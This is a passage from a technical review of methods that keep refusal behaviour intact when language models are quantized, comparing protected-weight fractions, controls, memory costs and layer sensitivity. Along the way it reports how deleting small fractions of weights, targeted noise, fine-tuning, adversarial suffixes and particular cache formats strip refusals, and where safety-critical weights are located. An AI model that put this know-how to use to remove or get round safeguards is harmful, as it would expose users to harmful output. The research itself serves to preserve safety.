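| AWQ | 6.0% | 27 |
| Protected by refusal and fairness scores | 4.3% | 22 |
| Protected by SNIP | 3.8% | 25 |

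Both selections did better than AWQ, and neither was consistently better than the other. Perhaps both include the weights that matter. Any two selections of 60% share at least a third of their weights, and these two probably share many more. But the results would look much the same if keeping almost any 60% of the weights in 16-bit worked equally well.

Another missing control is selecting weights only by general importance. If keeping the weights that matter most on ordinary text in 16-bit protected refusal equally well, nobody would need refusal data or a separate safety score. This is plausible because many of the weights that score high for refusal also score high for general tasks. Chen and colleagues' experiment may already have been close to such a control, if their SNIP scores came mainly from the ordinary instructions in Alpaca-cleaned.

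The outcome might vary from model to model, so a control on a single model would not settle the question. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* reports such variation for the intermediate results that a model stores while it runs. In Gemma-2, the features that support refusal were outside the channels with extreme values, which had reduced the precision of the other channels. Giving each channel its own scale removed nearly all the damage. In Qwen-7B, the refusal features partly overlapped with the extreme channels, and the same remedy restored only some of the lost refusals. If weights behave similarly, exempting the generally important ones could preserve refusal in some models, by allowing finer rounding of neighbouring weights, but fall short in others.

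### The inverted score

Al Hakim and colleagues' test with a reversed ranking covered only fairness, and only on Gemma-7B. With the two terms of the fairness score swapped, the formula is

inverted score = I_gen − β × I_fair

They again kept the top 60% in 16-bit, with β = 1, and tested on StereoSet. It measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to an anti-stereotyped one, and the ideal is 50%. A second score combines this preference with the model's ability to choose a relevant sentence, and higher is better.

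| Gemma-7B | Stereotype preference | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 50.1% | 66.8 |
| AWQ | 50.5% | 66.0 |
| Protected, normal ranking | 50.2% | 66.5 |
| Protected, inverted score | 51.6% | 64.9 |

The order is what one would expect if the fairness score identifies weights that matter for fairness, but the differences are small. The gap between AWQ and the inverted score is equivalent to about 22 of StereoSet's 2,122 examples.

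It is also odd that the inverted selection did worse than AWQ alone even though it rounded fewer weights. Exempting a weight can make an output less accurate if its rounding error had been cancelling another weight's. In the earlier row of four weights, the exact output was 1.00 and plain rounding gave 0.90, but keeping only the fourth weight exact gives 0.86. But such effects should mostly average out over millions of weights, so part of the gap may be noise.

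It would also be useful to test an inverted refusal score, so that the same number of weights stay in 16-bit but they are the ones that matter least for refusal. If that model refused as reliably as the one with the normal ranking, the benefit would come from the number of exempt weights rather than their role in refusal.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

Neither study tested over-refusal. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval consist mainly of ordinary questions, so they would reveal a model that refused almost everything but could easily miss one that had started refusing harmless requests with alarming wording. *Silent Alarm* refers to two existing tests made of such requests.

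This test matters most for the protected Llama-3.1-8B, whose rate of safe answers on the English part of MultiJail was seven points higher than the 16-bit model's. If it refused no more harmless requests than the 16-bit model, compression would have made it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which would be surprising. If it also refused more harmless requests, it would only have become more cautious, and a developer could probably get the same effect more easily with a stricter system prompt.

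## How small can the protected fraction be?

Nobody has reported a test with a protected fraction below 20%. In the one study that went that low, the model refused about as reliably with 20% of its weights in 16-bit as with 60%, so a smaller share might also work. Other experiments have destroyed refusal by deleting less than 3% of a model's weights, but they don't show that protecting only those weights would preserve it.

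### From 60% down to 20%

Al Hakim and colleagues varied the protected fraction of Critical Weight Protection on Llama-3.1-8B only. They ran each fraction with β = 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, where β sets how heavily general importance counts against a weight. Cells with three figures give the results in that order. The HEx-PHI results are for β = 1.0 only.

| Share kept in 16-bit | Do-Not-Answer: ASR (%) | HEx-PHI: harmful answers out of 300 | SafetyBench: accuracy (%) |
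|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (original model) | 6.1 | 29 | 76.5 |
| 60% | 5.1 / 4.3 / 5.3 | 22 | 75.9 / 75.7 / 75.7 |
| 40% | 5.1 / 5.1 / 5.6 | 21 | 76.0 / 76.1 / 76.0 |
| 20% | 4.8 / 4.8 / 5.0 | 20 | 74.0 / 73.8 / 73.7 |
| 0% (plain AWQ) | 6.0 | 27 | 75.9 |

Changing the protected fraction made almost no difference to refusal. Averaged over the three values of β, the attack success rate (ASR) on Do-Not-Answer was 4.9% with 60% of the weights protected, 5.3% with 40% and 4.9% with 20%. For plain AWQ, the ASR had a standard deviation of 0.5 points across three random seeds, so differences this small are probably noise. The one-request differences on HEx-PHI are also too small to be meaningful.

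This is some evidence against the explanation that protection helps because keeping any large share of the weights in 16-bit reduces the total error. Keeping a random 60% of the weights in 16-bit would cut the typical error in a layer's output to 63% of its former size, but keeping a random 20% would cut it only to 89%. If the benefit depended on the number of exempt weights, most of it should have disappeared when the share fell from 60% to 20%.

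Two explanations remain. The weights that matter for refusal may all be in the top 20%, in which case the protected fraction could probably shrink further. Or the improvement may have little to do with protecting weights. The results favour the second explanation, because protection alone cannot explain why the ASR is 6.1% with all the weights in 16-bit and 6.0% with none, but lower at every setting in between.

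SafetyBench accuracy did vary with the protected fraction. With 20% protected, accuracy was about two points lower than with plain AWQ, or more than 200 of the 11,434 questions. This happened at all three values of β, so it is unlikely to be chance. The drop is hard to explain, because the protected model had fewer rounded weights than the AWQ model. The code for the protected models may round weights less accurately than the standard AWQ code, and protecting 40% or more may make up for it. Running the protected model's code with no weights exempt would show whether this is the cause.

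Al Hakim and colleagues conclude that performance stays relatively stable as the protected fraction shrinks. That is fair for refusal, but Llama-3.1-8B was a poor choice for finding a minimum. AWQ had not made the model less safe on either English refusal test, so there was no damage that too small a fraction could fail to prevent. The sweep also left out the Korean and Arabic requests on which protection had helped this model most.

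Llama-3.2-1B would be a better candidate, since its refusal rate fell 61.8 points under AWQ in Kadadekar's study. If protecting the top 1% of its weights prevented most of that drop and protecting a random 1% did not, that would be strong evidence that a small protected fraction can be enough.

### SNIP at the same fractions

Al Hakim and colleagues also ran the sweep with weights chosen by SNIP, which scores each weight by multiplying it by its gradient. The table compares SNIP with Critical Weight Protection (CWP) at β = 1.0.

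| Share kept in 16-bit | Do-Not-Answer ASR: CWP | Do-Not-Answer ASR: SNIP | HEx-PHI harmful answers: CWP | HEx-PHI harmful answers: SNIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.3% | 3.8% | 22 | 25 |
| 40% | 5.1% | 4.0% | 21 | 24 |
| 20% | 4.8% | 3.4% | 20 | 28 |

At every fraction, SNIP did better on Do-Not-Answer and worse on HEx-PHI. The gap on Do-Not-Answer grows from about 4 of the 939 requests to about 13 as the protected fraction falls from 60% to 20%. If the protected models varied between seeds as much as the AWQ model did, the gap at 20% is about three standard errors. The eight-request gap on HEx-PHI at 20% is weaker evidence because it is little more than one standard error if the two sets of answers are treated as independent.

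The paper nonetheless says that its own score outperforms SNIP, especially when fewer weights stay in 16-bit. This is true for fairness. Jigsaw tests whether a model classifies toxic comments equally well for different groups. With 20% of weights in 16-bit, the bias score was 0.743 with the paper's method and 0.730 with SNIP (higher is better). But the paper's method ranks weights by the sum of a fairness score and a refusal score, while SNIP as Chen and colleagues define it has no fairness term.

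The sum also makes it harder to tell how few weights must be protected to preserve refusal. Some of the protected 20% were chosen for fairness, and Al Hakim and colleagues do not report how many. If half were, the weights chosen for refusal make up only about 10% of the model. A sweep using the refusal score alone would give a clearer answer.

### Retraining 20% is not protecting 20%

A table in the Q-resafe paper looks like a second sweep, and it seems to show that 20% is far too little. Chen and colleagues report these results for a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-chat:

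| Share of weights updated | ASR | Training time (GPU hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 1.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 |
| 0% | 42.2% | none |

The percentages are the share of weights that the safety training was allowed to change. In the table, training more of the weights restores more refusal, with little further gain above 60%, which is a reason for the paper's default of training 60%. Every weight stays at 4 bits throughout, so the table does not show how many weights should stay in 16-bit.

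The jump to 42.2% does not test whether selecting safety-critical weights matters, because the 0% model had no safety training. The 100% model was safety-trained without any selection and was among the safest. Chen and colleagues nevertheless interpret the jump as proof that identifying these weights is crucial. To test that, they would have to train a random 20% of the weights and compare the result with 13.9%.

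### Deleting less than 3%

The idea that a tiny fraction might be enough comes mainly from deletion experiments. Wei and colleagues deleted weights that ranked high for refusal but not for utility, using the set difference described earlier. These are some of their results for Llama-2-7B-chat, which refused essentially all plain requests before deletion and had an average accuracy of 0.58 on six ordinary tasks:

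| Share of weights deleted | ASR, plain requests | ASR, adversarial suffixes | ASR, decoding attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46% | 6% | 94% | 84% | 0.55 |
| 0.86% | 6% | 97% | 89% | 0.58 |
| 0.94% | 21% | 97% | 89% | 0.55 |
| 2.10% | 70% | 99% | 91% | 0.53 |
| 2.41% | 92% | 97% | 95% | 0.51 |
| 2.99% | 87% | 98% | 93% | 0.52 |

Deleting 2% to 3% of the weights was enough to make the model answer most plain requests. The model kept most of its utility, though its accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.51, a loss of a third of its accuracy above chance (chance is about 0.375).

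With less than 1% of its weights deleted, the model still refused most plain requests but complied under attack. The effect was clearest in the larger Llama-2-13B-chat. None of the precomputed attack suffixes worked on the intact model, but after Wei and colleagues deleted between 0.5% and 1% of its weights, the same suffixes succeeded on 82% to 92% of requests. Tests of a small protected fraction should therefore include attacks, since plain requests might not reveal that refusal has become easier to bypass.

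Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, found much the same with larger pieces of the model, whole neurons and input channels. They scored each unit by how much its activity varies on harmful or ordinary requests and by the size of the weights attached to it, then sorted the units into those that matter only for safety, only for utility, for both, or for neither. In Llama-2-7B-chat, 1.3% of the units mattered only for safety. Deleting them raised the attack success rate without a system prompt from 18% to 84%, while average accuracy fell by only 1.3 points.

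Deleting the units that seemed to matter for neither safety nor utility, 14.8% of the total, raised the ASR only from 18% to 19%. The choice of units therefore matters far more than the number deleted. Deleting the utility-only units, 13.3% of the total, raised the ASR to 48% and severely damaged the model's accuracy, so refusal can also suffer when general ability does.

### Necessary but perhaps not sufficient

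The deletion results show that certain weights are necessary for refusal, at least when the model has no chance to adapt to losing them. Protecting only those weights would work if they were also sufficient, meaning that refusal survives rounding of all the others. Necessity doesn't guarantee this, because small errors across the other weights could still disrupt refusal.

Set difference makes this problem worse because it discards weights that rank high on utility, and those weights may matter just as much for refusal. Protecting only the 2.41% in the table would mean rounding more than half of the weights that rank in the top 5% for refusal.

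A rough calculation shows how concentrated refusal would have to be for a small fraction to work. Let *f* be the protected fraction. Suppose that rounding a protected weight would do *c* times as much damage to refusal as rounding any other weight, and that the damage from separate weights adds up. Protection then removes this share of the damage:

share removed = *c* × *f* / (*c* × *f* + 1 − *f*)

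Setting the share to 90% and solving for *c* gives *c* = 9 × (1 − *f*) / *f*.

| Protected fraction | How many times as much each protected weight must matter (*c*) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 6 |
| 40% | 14 |
| 20% | 36 |
| 3% | 291 |
| 1% | 891 |

Ratios in the hundreds are conceivable. Dettmers and colleagues found that 1% of the weights sometimes caused more than 75% of a layer's output error in LLaMA-65B, which implies that each of those weights caused about 300 times as much error, on average, as each of the others. But they measured error on general text. Nobody has measured the ratio for refusal, and we can't infer it from the deletion experiments, because deleting a weight and rounding it do different amounts of harm.

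Another deletion experiment comes closer to testing whether a subset of weights is enough for refusal. Wei and colleagues deleted the weights with the lowest refusal scores from Llama-2-7B-chat, and the attack success rate on plain harmful requests stayed close to zero with up to 55% of the weights gone. The remaining 45% were therefore enough to refuse such requests. Rounding weights usually harms a model much less than deleting that many, so protecting fewer than 45% should be enough when the others are only rounded, though how many fewer is unknown.

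### Freezing weights during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on ordinary data often weakens its refusals. If a small set of weights were enough for refusal, freezing them (holding them at their original values while the rest train) should prevent this. Two papers report experiments on this, with results that look contradictory.

Wei and colleagues froze the weights in Llama-2-7B-chat that ranked highest for refusal, then fine-tuned the rest on 10, 50 or 100 ordinary Alpaca instructions. The table gives the ASR on plain requests after fine-tuning.

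| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.61% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.22% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.83% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.05% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.27% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped only against the mildest fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the model complied with 89% of harmful requests even though two thirds of its weights, including those most important for refusal, were frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism.

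Li and Kim report success with a much smaller share. They froze the safety-only units and the top-ranked 6% of the units that serve both safety and utility, together about 7.5% of all units, then fine-tuned on all of Alpaca (52,000 examples) or on Dolly. In a second version, they froze all the units that matter for safety, about 72% of the total in Llama-2-7B-chat.

| ASR after fine-tuning | Before | Nothing frozen | 7.5% frozen | All safety units frozen |
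|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat, Alpaca, AdvBench | 0.2% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, Dolly, AdvBench | 0.2% | 11.9% | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, Dolly, HEx-PHI | 2.4% | 25.0% | 15.0% | 13.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Dolly, AdvBench | 1.5% | 61.2% | 51.4% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Dolly, HEx-PHI | 5.8% | 60.0% | 51.8% | 42.1% |

The abstract's claim that freezing 7.5% lets the model "retain its safety attributes" is too strong. Across the paper's ASR measures and its count of the most harmful answers, freezing 7.5% prevented 39% to 80% of the increase for Llama 2, but only 11% to 26% for Llama 3. These reductions may also not be due entirely to freezing 7.5%, because, according to a note to the results, the model first trained for one epoch (one pass through the data) with all the safety units frozen, and only then with 7.5% frozen.

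Li and Kim attribute their better result to their method, which selects whole units rather than single weights, compares them across the entire model rather than within each row, and distinguishes four groups instead of two. They conclude that the neuron is the basic unit of safety in a language model.

A simpler explanation is that their fine-tuning did much less damage. With nothing frozen, Llama-2-7B-chat complied with 5.3% of AdvBench requests after training on all of Alpaca. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the same model complied with 94% after training on 100 examples. Both tests drew on AdvBench and counted refusals by keyword. The number of examples is a poor guide to how harmful fine-tuning is, since settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data matter too. Freezing may work only against mild fine-tuning, however the weights are chosen. In the runs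 with 10 examples, freezing more weights did steadily reduce the ASR, which fits this pattern.

Neither paper froze a random selection of the same size. Li and Kim come closest by comparing their method with LoRA, which freezes all the original weights and trains small added matrices. After fine-tuning on Dolly, 27.2% of HEx-PHI answers received the highest harmfulness score with LoRA, compared with 18.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and 9.0% when they froze all the safety units. They take this as evidence that choosing the right units to freeze matters more than just leaving weights alone. The evidence is weak because LoRA also changes what is trained and usually uses a different learning rate.

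They also varied the fraction of shared units they froze and found that the benefit levelled off above about 9%. That figure is the closest thing to a minimum in any of these experiments, but it applies to mild fine-tuning of one model.

### Why rounding is a different kind of damage

The LoRA result shows why freezing experiments can't determine how small the protected fraction can be under quantization. LoRA leaves every original weight unchanged, but the model still loses refusals because the added matrices change its computation. Freezing even 100% of the weights may therefore not preserve refusal under fine-tuning. Under quantization, some protected fraction always preserves it, because keeping every weight in 16-bit leaves the original model unchanged.

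Fine-tuning also changes weights in a coordinated way. Each step moves all the trainable weights in directions that reduce the training loss, so many small changes can add up to a large change in behaviour. Rounding errors mostly point in unrelated directions and partly cancel. Suppose changing any one of a million weights shifts the model's tendency to refuse by the same small amount. The total shift is a million times that amount if all the shifts go the same way, but typically only √1,000,000 = 1,000 times that amount if their signs are random.

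The failure in Wei and colleagues' experiment is less discouraging for quantization than it first appears, because training can work around frozen weights, while rounding has no objective that would lead it to do so.

Chen and colleagues note that quantization alters the weights more than slight fine-tuning does, and at 4 bits it alters nearly every weight that is not exempt. Li and Kim's partial success therefore doesn't show that protecting 7.5% would be enough. In their experiment, the unfrozen part of the model still worked well and was improving at its new task, but in a 4-bit model, the protected weights would receive slightly wrong inputs from every earlier layer.

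The freezing results apply most directly to quantization methods that involve training, such as AQLM and QLoRA. In these methods, both rounding and training can damage safety, and storing the selected weights in 16-bit would address only the rounding. The rest of the model could still learn to comply with harmful requests, as it did when Wei and colleagues froze two thirds of the weights.

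## What does protection cost in memory and speed?

Critical Weight Protection by default keeps 60% of weights in 16-bit and stores the rest in 4-bit, so a model with 8 billion weights needs at least 11.2 GB. Plain 8-bit storage needs 8 GB and usually keeps refusal close to the original model's. Protection is therefore worth its memory only if it covers a small fraction of the weights or preserves refusal better than 8-bit storage does. Speed depends on where the protected weights are as well as on model size, because GPUs handle protected weights badly when they are scattered.

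### Average bits per weight

Let *p* be the protected fraction. If protected weights take 16 bits and the others take 4, the average is

16*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 12*p*

This average leaves out the record of which weights are protected. Without that record, 16 bits in the file could be read as either one protected weight or four rounded ones. The simplest record is a map with one bit per weight, which raises the average to 5 + 12*p* bits per weight.

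SpQR instead keeps the 4-bit matrix complete and stores the protected weights in a separate list. If each entry holds a 16-bit value and a 16-bit column index, the average is 4 + 32*p* bits per weight, where *p* is the fraction of weights protected.

For 8 billion weights, one bit per weight comes to exactly 1 GB, so the average bits per weight is also the size in gigabytes. The model takes 4 GB with every weight at 4 bits and 16 GB with none rounded. In between, the sizes in gigabytes are:

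| Protected fraction | No position record | One-bit map | Separate list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.1 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| 5% | 4.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 20% | 6.4 | 7.4 | 10.4 |
| 40% | 8.8 | 9.8 | 16.8 |
| 60% | 11.2 | 12.2 | 23.2 |

The list takes less memory than the map when fewer than 5% of weights are protected, and more above that. At 37.5% or more, the list makes the model at least as large as the uncompressed original. Compressing the map helps only when protected weights are rare. If they are scattered at random, a perfect code needs 0.08 bits per weight when 1% are protected, but 0.97 when 60% are.

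Real files are a little larger, mainly because each group of weights needs a scale. The 4-bit Gemma 3 that Rakka and colleagues cite takes 14.1 GB, while 27 billion weights at exactly 4 bits would take 13.5 GB.

### Plain 8-bit storage as a rival

Setting each formula equal to 8 gives the protected fraction at which protection costs as much as storing every weight at 8 bits:

- no position record: *p* = 4/12 ≈ 33%
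- one-bit map: *p* = 3/12 = 25%
- separate list: *p* = 4/32 = 12.5%

Two of the three fractions that Al Hakim and colleagues tested, 60% and 40%, are above all these limits. They also tested two 8-bit methods on the same models, FP8 and LLM.int8(), so their results allow a direct comparison with 60% protection:

| Test | Model | 16-bit | FP8 | LLM.int8() | 60% protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
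| Do-Not-Answer: ASR | Gemma-7B | 5.4% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 6.6% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 6.1% | 6.5% | 5.6% | 4.3% |
| | Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.2% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| HEx-PHI: harmful answers out of 300 | Gemma-7B | 28 | 28 | 29 | 28 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 29 | 29 | 26 | 22 |
| | Qwen-2.5-7B | 38 | 37 | 38 | 30 |
| MultiJail (English): safe answers | Gemma-7B | 92.9% | 92.4% | 93.1% | 92.5% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 83.3% | 82.3% | 83.1% | 90.3% |
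| | Qwen-2.5-7B | 87.1% | 86.7% | 88.1% | 88.6% |

The 8-bit models mostly stayed very close to the originals. The protected models did at least as well as both 8-bit versions in eight of the nine rows, but they led most clearly in rows where they also beat the 16-bit original, which preserving weights cannot explain. Only Gemma on Do-Not-Answer did noticeably worse at 8 bits than at 16. The protected model did 1.1 points better than the 8-bit model there, which is less than two standard errors if it varied between seeds as much as the AWQ model did.

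The comparison also puts 8-bit storage at an unnecessary disadvantage, because FP8 and LLM.int8() round the activations as well as the weights. Rounding activations can do serious damage by itself. Al Hakim and colleagues attribute the collapse of Gemma-7B under SmoothQuant, another 8-bit method, to sudden spikes in its activations. A developer who only wants a smaller file can round the weights to 8 bits without rounding the activations.

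Chen and colleagues' results favour protection. On average, their 4-bit protected models had an ASR within a point of the originals', while 8-bit AWQ raised the ASR by 6 to 10 points. If rounding caused that increase, protection would be worth the extra memory. But a difference in set-up could also explain it, and Kadadekar found almost no loss of refusal in 8-bit GGUF models.

Keeping the selected weights at 8 bits instead of 16 would save memory. The average would be 4 + 4*p* bits per weight, or 5 + 4*p* with a map, so protecting 60% of the weights would take 6.4 or 7.4 GB. Rounding errors are far smaller at 8 bits than at 4, so this should keep most of the benefit, but both direct studies used 16 bits. The trained version of Q-resafe and Wee and colleagues' contrastive loss are meant to make the model safe with every weight at the same low precision, so they need no extra memory.

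### What the direct studies measured

Al Hakim and colleagues say their method retains efficiency, but they measure fairness, safety and helpfulness, not memory or speed. By the formulas above, protecting 60% of the weights and rounding the rest to 4 bits saves between 24% and 30% of the original memory, compared with 75% when all the weights are rounded. Chen and colleagues report the GPU hours for their safety training, which is done only once. They don't report what fraction of the weights is protected in their training-free models, so readers can't calculate how large those models are.

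An experiment can validly test how compression affects refusals without saving any memory. The software can round numbers to 4 bits and immediately convert them back to 16 bits, so the model behaves like a compressed one but uses the same amount of memory as before. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* uses this technique for most of its tests. The technique is a sensible way to study behaviour, but measuring memory savings and speed still requires building and timing the compressed version.

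Published speeds for uniform formats allow a rough estimate of the best-case speed of a partly protected model. Rakka and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B on an H100 produces 136 tokens per second at 16 bits, 159 at 8 bits and 212 at 4 bits, or 7.4, 6.3 and 4.7 milliseconds per token. If time per token rises linearly with average bits per weight between 4 and 16 bits, and mixing 4-bit and 16-bit weights adds no delay, a model with 20% of its weights protected would produce about 190 tokens per second. One with 60% protected would produce about 158, no faster than uniform 8-bit storage.

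### Why scattered 16-bit weights slow a GPU

A GPU runs many threads at once, typically in groups of 32 that carry out the same instruction together. It works fastest when the threads in a group read neighbouring data and process it the same way. A uniform 4-bit matrix suits this well because weight *n* starts at bit 4*n*, so each thread can find its weights independently.

If 16-bit weights are mixed in, weight *n* starts at bit

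4*n* + 12 × (number of protected weights before it)

Each thread now needs the number of protected weights that come before its own. The threads also need different instructions, since a 4-bit weight has to be unpacked and multiplied by its scale and a 16-bit weight does not. When a group contains both kinds, the GPU usually runs one set of instructions after the other, leaving some threads idle during each set. If 1% of the weights are protected at random, about 28% of groups of 32 weights contain at least one protected weight, and if 20% are protected, more than 99.9% do.

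Storing the protected weights in a separate list avoids the mixing, but the extra pass over the list reads inputs from scattered positions, and rows with many protected weights take longer than rows with few. These overheads are tolerable for SpQR, whose outliers usually make up 1% of the weights or less. If 60% of the weights were protected, the list for an 8-billion-weight model would have 4.8 billion entries and take up 19.2 GB by itself.

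### Whole channels and whole layers

Protecting whole columns of a matrix solves most of these problems. One flag covers thousands of weights, so recording their positions takes almost no memory, and the average is about 4 + 12*p bits per weight, where p is the fraction of weights protected. The software can place the protected columns side by side, reorder the inputs to match, and do one 16-bit and one 4-bit matrix multiplication. LLM.int8() separates columns with very large inputs in a similar way.

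Keeping whole layers in 16-bit is simpler still, because each multiplication uses a single format and existing software can run it. In an 8-billion-weight model with 32 equal layers, each layer kept in 16-bit instead of 4-bit adds 0.375 GB (12 GB / 32). Up to ten layers could stay in 16-bit before the model reached the 8 GB it would need in plain 8-bit storage.

Protecting a large unit also protects many weights that don't need it. Suppose 1% of a model's weights are critical for refusal and are spread evenly. Every column of 4,096 weights would then contain about 41 of them, so there would be no reason to protect one column before another. Larger units make sense only if the critical weights are clustered.

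Wei and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B-chat, the top 5% of weights for refusal and the top 5% for utility overlapped less in the MLP matrices, which process each position in the text separately, than in the attention matrices. These overlap measurements are more useful than their weight selections for finding where safety-critical weights are concentrated, because the researchers ranked weights within each row, which spreads the selection evenly across rows.

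Refusal weights in the MLP matrices are thus less likely to also matter for general ability, so a method tuned on general text is less likely to preserve them. This is a reason to give those matrices extra precision. But they hold about two thirds of the weights in Llama-2's blocks, so keeping them all in 16-bit would raise the average to about 12 bits per weight.

Wei and colleagues also tested directions in a matrix's output as the unit, instead of single weights or columns. A matrix with 4,096 rows outputs 4,096 numbers, and some combinations of these numbers, called directions, account for most of the output when the model writes a refusal. In one experiment, they took the six directions most important for refusal in each matrix and deleted the part that did not overlap with the 96 most important for utility. The model then complied with 71% of plain harmful requests and 97% of those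 with adversarial suffixes, while its accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed at 0.58.

Directions would be cheap to protect. A small correction, stored in 16-bit, could cancel a matrix's rounding error along six directions. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix it needs

6 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 49,152 numbers

or 0.05 bits per weight, and the GPU can apply it with two small, regular multiplications. The experiment shows only that refusal needs these directions. Errors in the remaining directions might still weaken it.

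### Where safety-critical weights sit

More direct evidence of clustering comes from Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*. Their score, called Expected Safety Impact (ESI), is

ESI(*w*) = |σ(*w*) × ∂S/∂*w*|

S is the average probability a judge model assigns to the model's answers to harmful requests being safe. The standard deviation σ(*w*) estimates how far the weight is likely to move. The score was designed for fine-tuning, but it also suits rounding better than SNIP does, because the rounding step depends on the largest weight in a group, which tends to grow with the standard deviation. SNIP instead multiplies by the size of the individual weight.

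To test the score, Qi and colleagues added random noise to 1% of the weights and measured the attack success rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests:

| Model | No noise | Random 1% | Top 1% by SNIP | Top 1% by ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 15.3% | 15.6% | 37.6% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 16.2% | 16.9% | 42.8% | 56.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 20.1% | 21.2% | 47.0% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.2% | 3.5% | 9.8% | 24.2% |

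Noise resembles rounding more than deletion does, and the random selections show that the choice of weights matters greatly. Gibberish is unlikely to explain the increases, because the judge counted only answers that fully carried out the request. However, the noise may not be the same size as 4-bit rounding errors, and rounding also changes the other 99% of the weights.

The choice of weights mattered in their training experiments too. Training only the top 1% of an unaligned Llama-3-8B's weights on refusals cut its ASR from 41.2% to 5.2%, while training a random 1% cut it to 32.7%. In another test, they fine-tuned aligned models on ordinary tasks, updating only 10% of the weights. For Llama-3-8B, the ASR on HarmBench rose by 9 to 11 points when those weights were chosen at random and by about 1 point when they had the lowest ESI scores. Because this second test froze 90% of the weights,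 it doesn't show how small a protected fraction can be.

Qi and colleagues then added up the scores by layer. In ordinary (dense) models, the critical weights were concentrated in the middle layers, especially in the value matrices, which produce the information that attention passes between positions. Many were also in the MLP matrices. In mixture-of-experts models, which have many MLPs, called experts, in each layer and use only a few for each token, the critical weights were mostly in the experts of the late layers.

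This difference greatly affects how much memory protection takes. The value matrices in Llama-3-8B hold only about 1.7% of its weights. Keeping all of them in 16-bit would add 0.2 GB and would need no position map. In Llama-2-7B the value matrices are four times as large, and protecting them would add 0.8 GB. Protecting experts takes far more memory. They hold about 95% of the weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B, so keeping just the experts in the last quarter of the layers in 16-bit would raise the average from 4 bits per weight to almost 7. Qi and colleagues did not quantize any models, so whether protecting value matrices preserves refusal is untested, though testing it would take little compute.

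Finding the top weights also takes memory. Storing a 32-bit score for each of 70 billion weights would take 280 GB. Qi and colleagues avoid this by estimating the cut-off from a 1% sample of each layer. They then process the model one layer at a time, keep only the scores above a slightly lowered cut-off, and sort those at the end.

### Sensitive layers differ between models

The best evidence that protecting whole layers can work comes from quantizing the KV cache instead of the weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* tests layers one at a time, rounding that layer's cache to 3 bits, leaving the others in 16-bit, and counting how many of the original refusals turn into compliance. Layers are numbered from 0.

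| Model | Number of layers | Most sensitive layer | Refusals lost from rounding that layer | Layers that each lose over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 0 | 68.8% | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 3 | 34.2% | 12 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 48 | 31 | 23.5% | 33 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 32 | 12 | 19.6% | 9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 1 | 5.4% | 0 |

With its whole cache at 4 bits, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals on AdvBench. Keeping the first two layers in 16-bit reduced the loss to 1.9%, while keeping two other layers in 16-bit, chosen by an attention-based rule, left it at 88.9%. The two mixed-precision versions use the same amount of memory, so the benefit must come from the choice of layers. The two direct studies of weight protection lack this kind of control.

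Other models were harder to protect this way. Phi-3.5-mini needed 15 of its 32 layers kept in 16-bit to reduce its loss at 3 bits from 43.8% to 6.9%. In Gemma-2-9B at 2 bits, protecting the first two layers reduced the loss only from 92.0% to 79.2%, but giving each group of 64 channels its own scale reduced it to 2.7%. Protecting more layers was not always better, since protecting Qwen's first four layers worked less well than protecting two.

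The added delay was under 1% compared with a uniform cache at the same bit-width. The reported memory overheads, however, look too low. The paper gives 7% for Qwen and 47% for Phi, which are simply the shares of layers protected (2 of 28 and 15 of 32). A layer kept in 16-bit takes four times as much memory as a 4-bit one, so Qwen's cache would grow by

(2/28) × (12/4) ≈ 21%

By the same reasoning, Phi's 3-bit cache would roughly triple in size.

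A layer with a sensitive cache need not have sensitive weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cache scan identified layer 3, whereas ESI located the critical weights of dense models in the middle layers. Both results can be right, because ESI estimates the effect of a typical change to a weight, while the scan includes the actual rounding error, which is largest where extreme values stretch the scale. A developer who wants to protect whole layers of weights would need a similar scan that rounds the weights one layer at a time, which takes 32 refusal tests for a 32-layer model.

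The memory used to protect weights could instead be spent on finer quantization scales. Shrinking the groups that share a 16-bit scale from 128 weights to 32 adds 0.375 bits per weight, as much as keeping one layer in 32 at 16 bits. Hu and Ramachandran found that finer scales were the better use of storage for general accuracy, but they did not test refusal.

The cache results also show that formats with the same number of bits can differ in safety. With vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals when the cache used one 8-bit floating-point format and 7.1% with a more precise one. It lost only 0.2% under simulated 8-bit rounding with evenly spaced levels. The weights stayed in 16-bit throughout, so a model with fully protected weights could still lose refusals if the server compresses its cache.

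## How can safety-critical weights be kept out of the pruning mask?

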